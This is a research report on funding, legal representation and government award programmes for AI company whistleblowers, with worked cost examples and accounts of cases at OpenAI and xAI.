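AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* states that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. It cites Fedweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*, which supports only the lower figure, and only with one person's experience. That person, who spent $20,000 on legal fees and lost their home, was one of 21 Department of Veterans Affairs employees surveyed for GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) after settling retaliation complaints. Another respondent reported $40,000 in fees. GAO warned that its results did not represent all whistleblowers even at that department.

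The article AIWI cites does not support the upper figure of $200,000, but the figure is not implausible. Of the 40 people who gave Kenny and Fotaki an estimate of their legal costs, 17 had spent less than £10,000, 13 between £10,000 and £100,000, and 10 more than that, including two who had spent over £1 million. Because costs vary so widely, an AI insider would benefit from a lawyer's estimate for each stage of their own case, such as a first complaint, settlement talks and a trial.

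Of these people, 48 said whether they had received help with legal fees. Twenty-one had, usually because a lawyer waived part or all of the bill. A nonprofit had helped only three.

### How the three funds compare

| | LASST | The Signals Network | Psst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Insiders with AI safety concerns, and their supporters | Whistleblowers in many sectors | Current and former technology insiders |
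| Where | US legal matters | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| Living costs | No | Short-term only | During legal proceedings |
| Security and counselling | No | Yes | Yes |
| When it pays | Usually after the applicant incurs the cost | Preferably before | Can pay before |
| Applicant's own means | Whistleblowers need not prove need | Considered | Considered case by case |

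These rules come mainly from AIWI's comparison and its profiles of the funds. All three funds decide case by case and set the size of each grant.

LASST's fund is the narrowest. It would not pay for a therapist, a bodyguard or a publicist, but it covers almost any legal expense connected with good-faith whistleblowing about AI safety. According to AIWI, this includes advice on how to go public and technical experts whose work supports the legal case. LASST could, for example, pay a biologist if a lawyer needs one to explain a model's test results.

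Supporters can apply to LASST too. If a company subpoenaed a whistleblower's husband for their text messages, he could ask the fund to pay for his own lawyer. LASST would consider his financial need, but it does not require whistleblowers to prove theirs, so it is a good choice for a well-paid engineer who has savings but could not afford a long lawsuit.

LASST prefers to pay after an applicant has incurred a cost, which can be a problem at the start of a case. A lawyer quoted one of Kenny and Fotaki's interviewees $20,000 to begin and $500 an hour. LASST can pay in advance if circumstances require it, so an applicant facing a bill like that may want to ask for advance payment before signing with the lawyer.

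### Applying to The Signals Network

The Signals Network's Whistleblower Protection Fund pays for a much wider range of needs, including temporary relocation and help finding work. It is open to people the group does not otherwise support. This is useful for clients of Whistleblower Aid, which AIWI lists as giving no financial support.

The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund* defines a whistleblower as someone who has publicly disclosed wrongdoing, or is in the process of doing so, to recipients such as the media or regulators. An employee who lost a job after complaining only to a manager may not qualify. But the application form lists internal reporting as a form of whistleblowing, so it is still worth asking.

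The Signals Network's *TSN Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024) asks how much money the whistleblower needs, what for, and by when. It also asks whether they could pay for it themselves, what retaliation they have suffered, and whether they have approached other donors. A journalist or lawyer can apply on a whistleblower's behalf with their permission.

AIWI says a formal application requires a lawyer, but neither the form nor the fund's own page mentions this. Having a lawyer check the completed form would be wise anyway, because it includes a written account of the disclosure and an employer might later try to obtain a copy.

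It is also unclear how quickly the fund decides. AIWI's profile gives one to two days, apparently in The Signals Network's own words, but The Signals Network warns on its site that an application "will take time to process". Staff first assess the case's impact on the public and on the people involved. If they and the executive director support it, three members from the group's two boards decide. The recipient then signs a form setting out the grant's conditions. Two days might be realistic in an emergency, but applicants can't count on it.

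Most people the group supports do not receive money from the fund. The Signals Network says it supported 40 whistleblowers in 2024 and gave direct financial support to 13. AIWI's statement that dozens benefit from the fund every year is hard to reconcile with that figure. Halgand-Mishra (2025) put the group's annual budget at about $1 million, so a single legal bill of $200,000 would use a fifth of it. Finding a lawyer who works for free is often more realistic. AIWI's *The Signals Network* reports that the group finds one for 70% of its clients.

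### Psst's fund

Psst's fund can pay for lawyers, court fees, investigations, security, mental health care, and living expenses during legal proceedings, and AIWI lists no type of expense that it excludes. However, another AIWI profile describes the fund as small, and AIWI's comparison says it gives only limited help with outside lawyers. Psst has less need to pay them because, as Jones reported, the lawyers in its network work either for free or for a share of any money the client wins.

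### Whether the funds are open

The Signals Network invites applications to its fund on its site and still listed grants among its services in mid-2026. The status of the other two is less certain. Psst's *About Us* page does not mention a fund, so the evidence for Psst's fund comes from AIWI's comparison, last updated in November 2025.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, an entry in a directory of public-interest technology projects, lists LASST's fund as inactive. The entry, last edited in April 2026, five months after AIWI updated its page, gives no reason. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026), the directory's entry for AIWI's page, wrongly names Psst as the parent organisation, so the "inactive" label is weak evidence that LASST has stopped making grants. It is still a good reason to ask LASST before relying on a grant.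 Even if the fund has closed, LASST's own lawyers may still be able to give free advice.

### Sharing a case between funds

A whistleblower can receive money from more than one fund. For example, AIWI says LASST could pay legal expenses while another fund helps with counselling or living costs. AIWI advises whistleblowers to approach one organisation first and, if they consent, let it contact the others, so that fewer people learn about the case. In an emergency, it suggests applying to several at once and telling each about the other applications.

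The order in which a whistleblower applies to funds matters when the funds have different rules. An AI insider in the United States could ask LASST to pay the lawyer and keep The Signals Network's smaller grants for needs that LASST excludes. The contractor in Kenya could not ask LASST to pay for a dispute under Kenyan law, and would have to ask The Signals Network or Psst to pay for everything.

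### Help other than money

Security help can begin before a disclosure, with advice on devices and accounts, and it can already be urgent then. Daniel Berulis found a threatening letter on his door while his disclosure to Congress was still in preparation. The Signals Network works with specialists in digital and physical security and can arrange a temporary safe house. Psst handles security with its own staff.

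Whistleblowers may need help with the press even if they know what they want to say. Some of the people Kenny and Fotaki interviewed had agreed to appear on television programmes and were then ambushed on air by representatives of their former employers. Others wished they had learned more about a reporter before making contact. An adviser can ask a producer who else will appear and what the questions will cover, and can help a whistleblower explain a technical problem without overstating it. The Signals Network provides this help through its staff and outside specialists, while Psst provides it in-house.

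Many whistleblowers need counselling. About two-thirds of the people in Kenny and Fotaki's survey said their mental health had worsened, and everyone surveyed linked changes in their health to the disclosure. Kenny and Fotaki also noted that therapists vary in how well they understand whistleblowers' problems. The Signals Network and Psst find counsellors through their networks. Attorney-client privilege may not cover conversations with a counsellor or press adviser, so clients should ask their lawyer what they can safely say about company secrets.

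Finding another job can be the hardest part of whistleblowing. Only 22 of the 77 people who answered Kenny and Fotaki's question about blacklisting said they had not been blacklisted. The Signals Network looks for jobs, fellowships and business opportunities for its clients. AIWI gives conflicting accounts of Psst. It lists career support among the costs Psst's fund covers, but says elsewhere that support after a case ends is not Psst's focus.

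None of this help is guaranteed. The Signals Network warns that whistleblowers cannot count in advance on any of its services being available. Someone planning a disclosure should therefore find out beforehand what a group can offer, and keep enough savings to manage for a while without its help.

### Mark MacGann and Anika Navaroli

Mark MacGann was Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Nieman Reports' *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’*. In 2022 he gave journalists more than 124,000 internal documents about the company's lobbying and its treatment of drivers. The Signals Network (2022) said it was giving him legal and advocacy support so that the documents would have a lasting effect on workers' rights and the regulation of technology companies.

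Much of the advocacy came after the newspapers published their stories. In October 2022 MacGann told the European Parliament that he supported a proposed EU law to improve conditions for people who work through apps. The Signals Network publicised his appearance in *Uber whistleblower calls on lawmakers to defend the rights of platform workers*. Its public accounts of his case do not mention a grant, though it might have kept one private. MacGann now sits on Psst's board.

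Anika Navaroli told Congress that Twitter had bent and broken its own rules before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She later said in a testimonial published by The Signals Network that speaking out "would never have been possible" without the group's help. She does not say whether that help was legal advice, counselling, money or something else. The group also publicised her later work, including a planned talk at a 2023 digital rights conference in Costa Rica.

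### A budget for six months without work

Amira, from the earlier example, knows that her company misled investors about its safety testing. Suppose she reports it to the SEC and the company fires her. She turns down severance pay because she would have to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and she spends six months looking for work. The amounts below are illustrative, but her lawyer's fees match the higher of the two figures from GAO's survey.

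| Item | Cost | Funds that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's fees | $40,000 | LASST or The Signals Network; Psst in part |
| Court fees and a technical expert | $5,000 | LASST; the others for at least the court fees |
| Rent, food and health insurance | $36,000 | The Signals Network for a short time; Psst during legal proceedings |
| Weekly counselling | $5,200 | The Signals Network or Psst |
| Home and device security | $3,000 | The Signals Network or Psst |
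| One month in temporary housing | $4,000 | The Signals Network; possibly Psst |
| Press adviser | $3,000 | The Signals Network or Psst |
| Career coaching | $2,000 | The Signals Network; possibly Psst |
| Total | $98,200 | |

In a good outcome, LASST would pay the $45,000 in legal costs, and The Signals Network would pay $29,200 for two months of living expenses and everything else on the list. Amira would still need $24,000 for the other four months of rent, food and insurance. She could ask Psst for some of it if she had started legal proceedings, or use savings and unemployment benefits.

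If LASST no longer made grants, the gap would grow to $69,000 unless another fund helped or her lawyer agreed to work without payment up front. The $40,000 legal budget might also be too small. At $500 an hour, it buys 80 hours of a lawyer's time, which could be enough for a complaint and some negotiation but probably not for a trial.

The funds help with expenses but do not replace a salary. If Amira earned $200,000 a year, she would lose $100,000 in pay over the six months, not counting any unvested company shares. She might recover some of this through a retaliation claim, but nine of the 21 people in GAO's survey waited between two and six years for a settlement. If she took a year to find work, as the average whistleblower did in the study by Dey and colleagues, she would need another $36,000 for living costs. The Signals Network does not cover long-term living expenses, so she would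 probably have to pay most of that herself.

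## Specialist law firms, fees and government awards

Amira might not need $40,000 for a lawyer. Many whistleblower firms work for a contingent fee, which the client pays only if the case brings in money. In a case like hers, the money could come from a whistleblower award, a share of what a government agency collects because of the client's information. Dave Joch of Outten & Golden says the vast majority of whistleblower lawyers will make a first assessment of a person's information for free.

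### Five firms and their work

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto advertises $125 million in SEC awards, including almost $13.5 million for one anonymous client in May 2021. The firm does not say whether any of its clients worked in AI. In its guide for AI employees, it says no whistleblower law is specific to AI, but that stopped being true in California when SB 53 took effect.

Phillips & Cohen also handles award cases. Its partner Sean McKessy was the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, according to the firm's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

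Mary Inman, who chairs Psst's board, is a partner at a third award firm, Whistleblower Partners. Her clients include Frances Haugen and Tyler Shultz, according to Whistleblower Partners' *Mary Inman*. She brings claims under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, and under federal award programmes for securities, commodities, tax, money laundering and vehicle safety. Much of her work is in health care. One client accused Kaiser Permanente of defrauding a federal insurance programme by exaggerating how sick its patients were, and the case settled in 2026 for $581 million.

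Katz Banks Kumin often works alongside nonprofits. It represented Peiter Zatko together with Whistleblower Aid, and AIWI says they sent his disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the FTC and congressional committees. The firm also handles the employment side of the Meta researchers' case.

Outten & Golden represents both whistleblowers seeking awards and employees in disputes with their employers. Joch warns clients about a February 2026 ruling by a Manhattan judge. A defendant had used a non-confidential AI service to write documents that he then sent to his lawyers, and the judge held that the documents were not privileged. The ruling is another reason for AI insiders not to use chatbots to write their case summaries.

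A firm like this could handle both Amira's claim for an SEC award and a lawsuit over her dismissal.

### How the government sets an award

The Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's whistleblower programme. To qualify for an award under *§ 78u–6* of the U.S. Code, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of the money collected, split between the whistleblowers if there are several. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else.

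Whistleblowers receive no share of a fine, however large, until the company pays it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators significant time but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money when it granted the award.

The SEC normally pays the full 30% if the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did not take part in the wrongdoing, delay unreasonably or interfere with the company's own reporting system. It can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help.

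In larger cases, the SEC looks at how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It may pay more to someone who also reported the problem internally. In the 2025 fiscal year, it reduced eight awards for late reporting and four because the whistleblower had joined in or profited from the misconduct. Since 2022, it has been allowed to consider the size of an award only to increase it, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*.

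The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, and a company that loses can owe triple damages. If the government takes over the case, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds, under *31 USC 3730*. If the government stays out and the whistleblower wins, the range is 25% to 30%, according to Price Benowitz's *False Claims Act Relator Awards*. The defendant also has to pay the whistleblower's reasonable legal fees, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

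The act has no $1 million minimum, but it covers only fraud against the government. An AI developer might be liable if it sold a model to a federal agency and lied about the safety tests the contract required. Lying to private investors would not be enough.

### What the lawyer takes

A contingent fee is a share of the client's award, not of the government's recovery. The Tech Worker Handbook, which Inman worked on with The Signals Network and the Pinterest whistleblower Ifeoma Ozoma, lists typical fees of 40% of the award in False Claims Act cases and 30% to 33% in cases with regulators.

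AIWI incorrectly says on its page about defence grants that lawyers receive 15% to 30% of any government recovery. That range is the whistleblower's share under the False Claims Act. If a lawyer took 30% of a $20 million SEC recovery, the fee would be $6 million, equal to the largest award the client could receive.

Suppose the SEC collects $20 million from Amira's company and awards her 20%, and her lawyer charges 35%, slightly above the handbook's range. The table compares her case with one where the SEC imposes a sanction of only $800,000, and with Ben's complaint about a skipped safety test from the earlier example, assuming the company broke no securities rule.

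| | $20 million collected | $800,000 sanction | No securities violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC award | $4,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lawyer's 35% fee | $1,400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Client keeps | $2,600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Client's result if the lawyer instead bills 80 hours at $500 | $3,960,000 | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |

These figures leave out tax and expenses. The handbook says the lawyer's percentage applies to what remains after expenses. If expenses in Amira's case were $50,000, her lawyer would take 35% of the remaining $3.95 million, and she would keep $2,567,500. If the contract applied the percentage before expenses were deducted, she would keep $17,500 less.

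Amira might receive more if the SEC collected $16 million instead of $20 million. The maximum award on $16 million is 30%, or $4.8 million. Because that is below the $5 million limit, the SEC would normally pay her the full amount, which is $800,000 more than a 20% award on $20 million.

The $800,000 sanction produces no award because it is below the threshold, but a later order in the same case could change that. If the SEC won another $300,000 and collected both amounts, the total would be $1.1 million and a 30% award would be $330,000. The lawyer would receive $115,500 and the client $214,500. However, a firm deciding whether to take the case could not count on a second order.

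Ben's complaint gives the SEC nothing to enforce, so a firm paid only a share of any award would earn nothing from it. The handbook says a lawyer cannot work on contingency if the legal action is unlikely to bring the client money.

Even Amira's case could be a poor investment for a firm. If its lawyers thought she had a one in ten chance of winning the $4 million award, their expected fee would be $140,000. That would pay for 280 hours of work at $500 an hour, and an SEC investigation can take years. A firm might turn her down because the case is too uncertain, even if it believed everything she said.

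### Paying by the hour and recovering fees

Hourly billing lets a firm take Ben's case because the lawyer earns the same whether or not anyone recovers money, but Ben takes the financial risk. The handbook suggests that clients require the lawyer to get written consent before charging more than an agreed maximum. For a limited task, such as reviewing a non-disclosure agreement, Ben would know the cost in advance with a flat fee.

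Amira should be more suspicious of an hourly fee. Leah Judge, then a lawyer at Constantine Cannon, says in the handbook that no lawyer in an award case should charge by the hour. A firm that insists on hourly fees may doubt that the SEC will pay an award.

Dismissal can make a case easier to fund, because an employer that loses a Dodd-Frank retaliation lawsuit must pay the employee double back pay, reasonable legal fees and expert witness fees. The employee in the $800,000 case could sue if the company fired them for reporting to the SEC, because the protection does not depend on the size of the sanction. If they earned $200,000 a year and were out of work for a year, double back pay would be $400,000. This gives a lawyer a reason to take the case even though the SEC will pay no award.

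The handbook puts contingent fees in employment cases at 30% to 40%. The client should ask whether the fees the employer pays will count towards the lawyer's percentage. Otherwise, the client and the lawyer may disagree about who gets that money.

Ben could not use Dodd-Frank, but Debevoise points out that employees fired after raising concerns about AI risks may be able to sue under state laws, such as New York's section 740, without involving the SEC.

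Fee recovery leaves a serious gap for AI insiders who need advice before making a disclosure, because it pays only after an employer has retaliated and the employee has won. Insiders who cannot afford to pay a lawyer by the hour may need a nonprofit.

### What the nonprofits charge

| | Cost to the client |
|---|---|
| LASST, Psst and The Signals Network | Free legal advice |
| Whistleblower Aid | No fees, except a small share of any SEC award |
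| Government Accountability Project | A greatly reduced rate, or free for clients who are unemployed and without resources |

AIWI does not give Whistleblower Aid's percentage. If it were 5%, the group would receive $200,000 of Amira's $4 million award, compared with $1.4 million for the private firm. Whistleblower Aid sometimes works with a private firm, so a client should ask how much the two would take in total.

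The Government Accountability Project is the only one of the five that routinely charges clients. Clients with jobs pay a reduced rate, while those who have lost their jobs and have no resources pay nothing until they find work again. If a retaliation claim reaches active litigation, the group also asks clients to contribute what they can afford toward the costs, which they can usually recover if they win or settle.

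A client who gets free advice from the other groups may still have to pay a lawyer. Psst and LASST may refer a client to an outside lawyer, who could charge by the hour or take a share of any award. The client should find out who will pay before signing that lawyer's retainer.

### Filing anonymously with the SEC

A lawyer can also keep the client's name out of an SEC filing. Anyone can send an anonymous tip without a lawyer. But to be eligible for an award, anonymous filers must have a lawyer and provide the lawyer's contact details, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*.

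The lawyer first checks the client's identity, and the client signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The lawyer then submits the tip and certifies that they have verified the client's identity. Without this certification, the SEC may not consider the client for an award, according to the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals*. The SEC (2010) proposed these rules to discourage false tips.

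According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *What Does Anonymous SEC Whistleblowing Involve?*, the lawyer then acts as a go-between. If investigators ask what a document means, the lawyer asks the client and relays the answer. The client can also apply for an award anonymously, but must tell the SEC who they are before it pays. The SEC needs to know because the law bars some people from receiving awards, including employees of certain regulators and anyone convicted of a crime related to the case.

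Anonymity may not last that long. Investigators may be able to identify the client from the information, or may need the client to testify, as MoloLamken's *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* explains. The statute requires the SEC to keep identifying information confidential unless it must give it to a defendant in a public proceeding. The SEC can also share the information with the Justice Department and foreign authorities.

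Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's guide for AI employees is therefore too reassuring when it promises that the SEC will not publicly disclose anything that might identify them. The employer may also guess who made the report. In the earlier example, only three people knew about the biological weapons test, so leaving a name off the form would do little to hide which of them it was.

### Do awards distort motives?

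Opponents worry that awards encourage employees to bypass their company. Debevoise, which advises employers, makes this point about a Justice Department programme that began in 2024. The programme pays for information about corporate crime only if the department does not already have it, so an employee has a reason to report before the company does. At an AI developer, the manager who could have stopped a dangerous release might hear about the problem too late.

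Awards can also change what a case is about. A client may care most that a model can help someone make a weapon, while a lawyer on a contingent fee has to look for evidence that the company misled investors. If the case reaches court, the company can point out that its main accuser stands to make millions.

The SEC's rules reduce some of these problems by rewarding internal reports and penalising delay, but they don't stop people from wasting the agency's time. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the about 27,000 tips the SEC received in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency also barred five people from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous award claims.

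Supporters reply that whistleblowers lose too much to act without compensation. The Senate committee that drafted the Dodd-Frank provisions wrote that whistleblowers risk "career suicide" (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). A client who pays a 35% fee needs an award of about $438,000 to cover the average loss of $285,000 in Kenny and Fotaki's survey. At least 14 of the 27 people who received awards in roughly the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year got less than $500,000, which means many of them may have done little better than break even.

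Awards also pay for cases that nobody else would fund. Amira's lawyer might work for years before receiving the $1.4 million fee, which is more than The Signals Network's annual budget. No nonprofit in this field could support many cases of that size. This is a good argument for awards in securities cases, where I expect few whistleblowers to find other funding, but it doesn't help Ben.

### The SEC programme in 2026

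The SEC's awards fell steeply and have since partly recovered. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang, and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
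| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded $88 million, nearly 90% of which went to three people. It granted about $70 million more before the fiscal year ended.

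Figures in Wang's August article show an average award of more than $3 million, well above the year before, although the article described the average as a historic low. The median was below $500,000 after Wang excluded outliers, but Wang gives no medians for earlier years, so it is unclear whether that was a record low.

Wang also quotes Stephen Kohn, who argues that small awards and overly technical denials discourage senior executives from coming forward. Kohn is a founding partner of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which earns more when awards are larger. Smoak, writing for another whistleblower firm, agrees that the SEC has become less generous but thinks the agency still strongly supports the programme.

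The SEC pays awards from a fund that held about $319 million at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and the law forbids it to consider the fund's balance when setting an award, so a shortage of money does not explain the smaller awards. A decline in enforcement is the bigger threat to future awards. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC had collected every dollar, the awards could not exceed about $330 million.

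AI cases have an even shorter record. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 whose targets include AI-related fraud, but by March 2026 it had brought only one such case under its current leadership, according to Debevoise. A firm assessing Amira's claim would therefore have few past cases to compare it with. Debevoise also notes that the time limit for securities fraud cases will outlast the current administration, so a later SEC could still act on her information. Waiting for that could reduce her award, however, because the SEC can cut awards for unreasonable delay.

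## AI company insiders who have been represented or supported

Lawyers and nonprofits have openly helped only a few AI insiders. Many of the public cases come from OpenAI, and the first to draw wide attention was about a contract, not a dangerous model.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, where he focused on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he believed the company was putting faster progress ahead of safety. OpenAI wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and he refused even though he could lose his vested equity. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

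People who signed also had to keep the agreement itself secret, so outsiders knew almost nothing about it until Kokotajlo described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum, on 11 May. Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation six days later, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the threat in the agreements. Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

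OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. It also promised to release those who had signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have been released without saying so, since someone with no wish to criticise OpenAI has little reason to announce it.

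Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had also represented Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo free help after the Vox story. Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name on to others who felt the same way. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that by mid-June he represented 15 former OpenAI employees, five more than a week earlier. He argued that California law treats vested options as wages, so OpenAI could not withhold them to make people sign a new agreement.

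OpenAI backed down before a court could rule on that argument. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute the change to press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but could not reveal its secrets.

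### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, and four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free.

The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to set up anonymous reporting, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who share confidential information about risks. They wanted these promises because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared could arise from legal conduct.

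The letter disclosed no secrets about any particular model, which made it safer to sign but gave the public less to judge. When the hosts of a New York Times podcast pressed Kokotajlo for examples of recklessness at OpenAI, he had trouble giving any, partly because of his confidentiality agreement. Lessig said his clients still worried that OpenAI might sue them.

OpenAI's spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. She pointed to an anonymous hotline OpenAI had opened two months earlier. Google did not respond to reporters. In October 2024 OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, which confirms that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI welcomed the publication but warned that the policy's protections against retaliation may not be legally binding.

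The seven named signers have done better than most of the whistleblowers in Kenny and Fotaki's survey. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders testified to the Senate in September 2024 and now works at Anthropic, as does Daniel Ziegler. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But most of the seven had already left the company they were criticising, and AI researchers were in great demand. Nobody outside the group knows what happened to the four anonymous signers who were still at OpenAI.

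### The anonymous complaint to the SEC

One or more current or former OpenAI employees asked Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto whether the company's agreements were legal. The firm concluded that they were not and filed a complaint with the SEC. On 1 July 2024 it sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, according to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*. AIWI dates the complaint to July, but the firm must have filed it earlier if it was already following up on the first of the month.

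The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and reported on it on 13 July. According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the letter accused OpenAI of at least four violations:

- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
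- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up any whistleblower award.

Rule 21F-17 targets these kinds of terms. Kohn asked the agency to demand every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, notify past and current staff of their right to report, and fine the company for every improper agreement. If 500 people had signed, fines of just over $2,000 per agreement would together have passed the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award.

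By then OpenAI had already promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy. The change did not resolve Kohn's complaint about the consent requirement. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time and how each had ended. He asked for answers by 15 August, but it is unclear whether he received them.

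No SEC action on the complaint is publicly known. The SEC publishes its penalties, so a fine would almost certainly have become public. But it can open and close an investigation without announcing either, and it does not have to investigate every complaint. The whistleblowers may know more than the public. The SEC's weaker enforcement of Rule 21F-17 under the current administration makes a future penalty less likely.

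### Twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit

Lessig represented former OpenAI employees again in April 2025, when he asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to accept a brief from twelve of them. They were not parties to the case, in which Musk alleged that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Four of the twelve, including Kokotajlo, had signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

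The researcher Todor Markov attached a three-page declaration. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in it he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about what he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. A year earlier, someone who had signed one of those agreements could have lost their equity for saying this. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his claims with caution. However, much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

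OpenAI did not directly answer the allegations about Altman. It said its nonprofit would remain, its mission would stay the same, and only its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve worked, had the same structure.

Fortune reported that five of the twelve also signed a letter to California's attorney general, who had to approve OpenAI's restructuring. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), but did not decide whether Markov was right about Altman.

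### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 after she opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. It is not publicly clear whether she has a lawyer.

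Sayidali and colleagues say OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, which also concerned child safety. They add that an employee in her position can almost never prove retaliation. California's SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because it covers risks on the scale of 50 deaths, not sexual content in a chatbot. Section 1102.5 could protect her if she told a manager that the plan might break a child protection law.

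Three more OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in the autumn. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It is unclear who, if anyone, represents them.

The two explanations may describe the same events. If a safety researcher gave confidential test results to the state attorney general, OpenAI might call it mishandling, but SB 53 could protect it as a disclosure. The law would not protect the researcher for sharing the same results with a friend at another company. A court would need to know what information each person shared and who received it.

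Twenty House Democrats responded quickly to the dismissals, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to continue a pause on its models until there was independent oversight, Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

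### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. xAI develops the chatbot Grok and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by the private law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out Kim's account. No nonprofit has said publicly that it helped him.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. In December it promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. He says he complained that month about how little xAI was spending on safety, and complained in January 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also worked on a study of Grok's political and racial bias.

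According to Kim, Ba replied that "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that AI would kill everyone anyway. On 8 July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler on the social media platform X. Kim planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September, but Ba fired him in a meeting on the 15th. Kim says Ba made several false accusations during the meeting and then withdrew them.

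The timing supports Kim's claim of retaliation, though xAI could reply that he had been complaining for nine months without losing his job. Kim also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba was ignoring Musk's instructions. This may help explain why Ba would want to silence Kim, but it makes it harder to argue that the whole company opposed safety.

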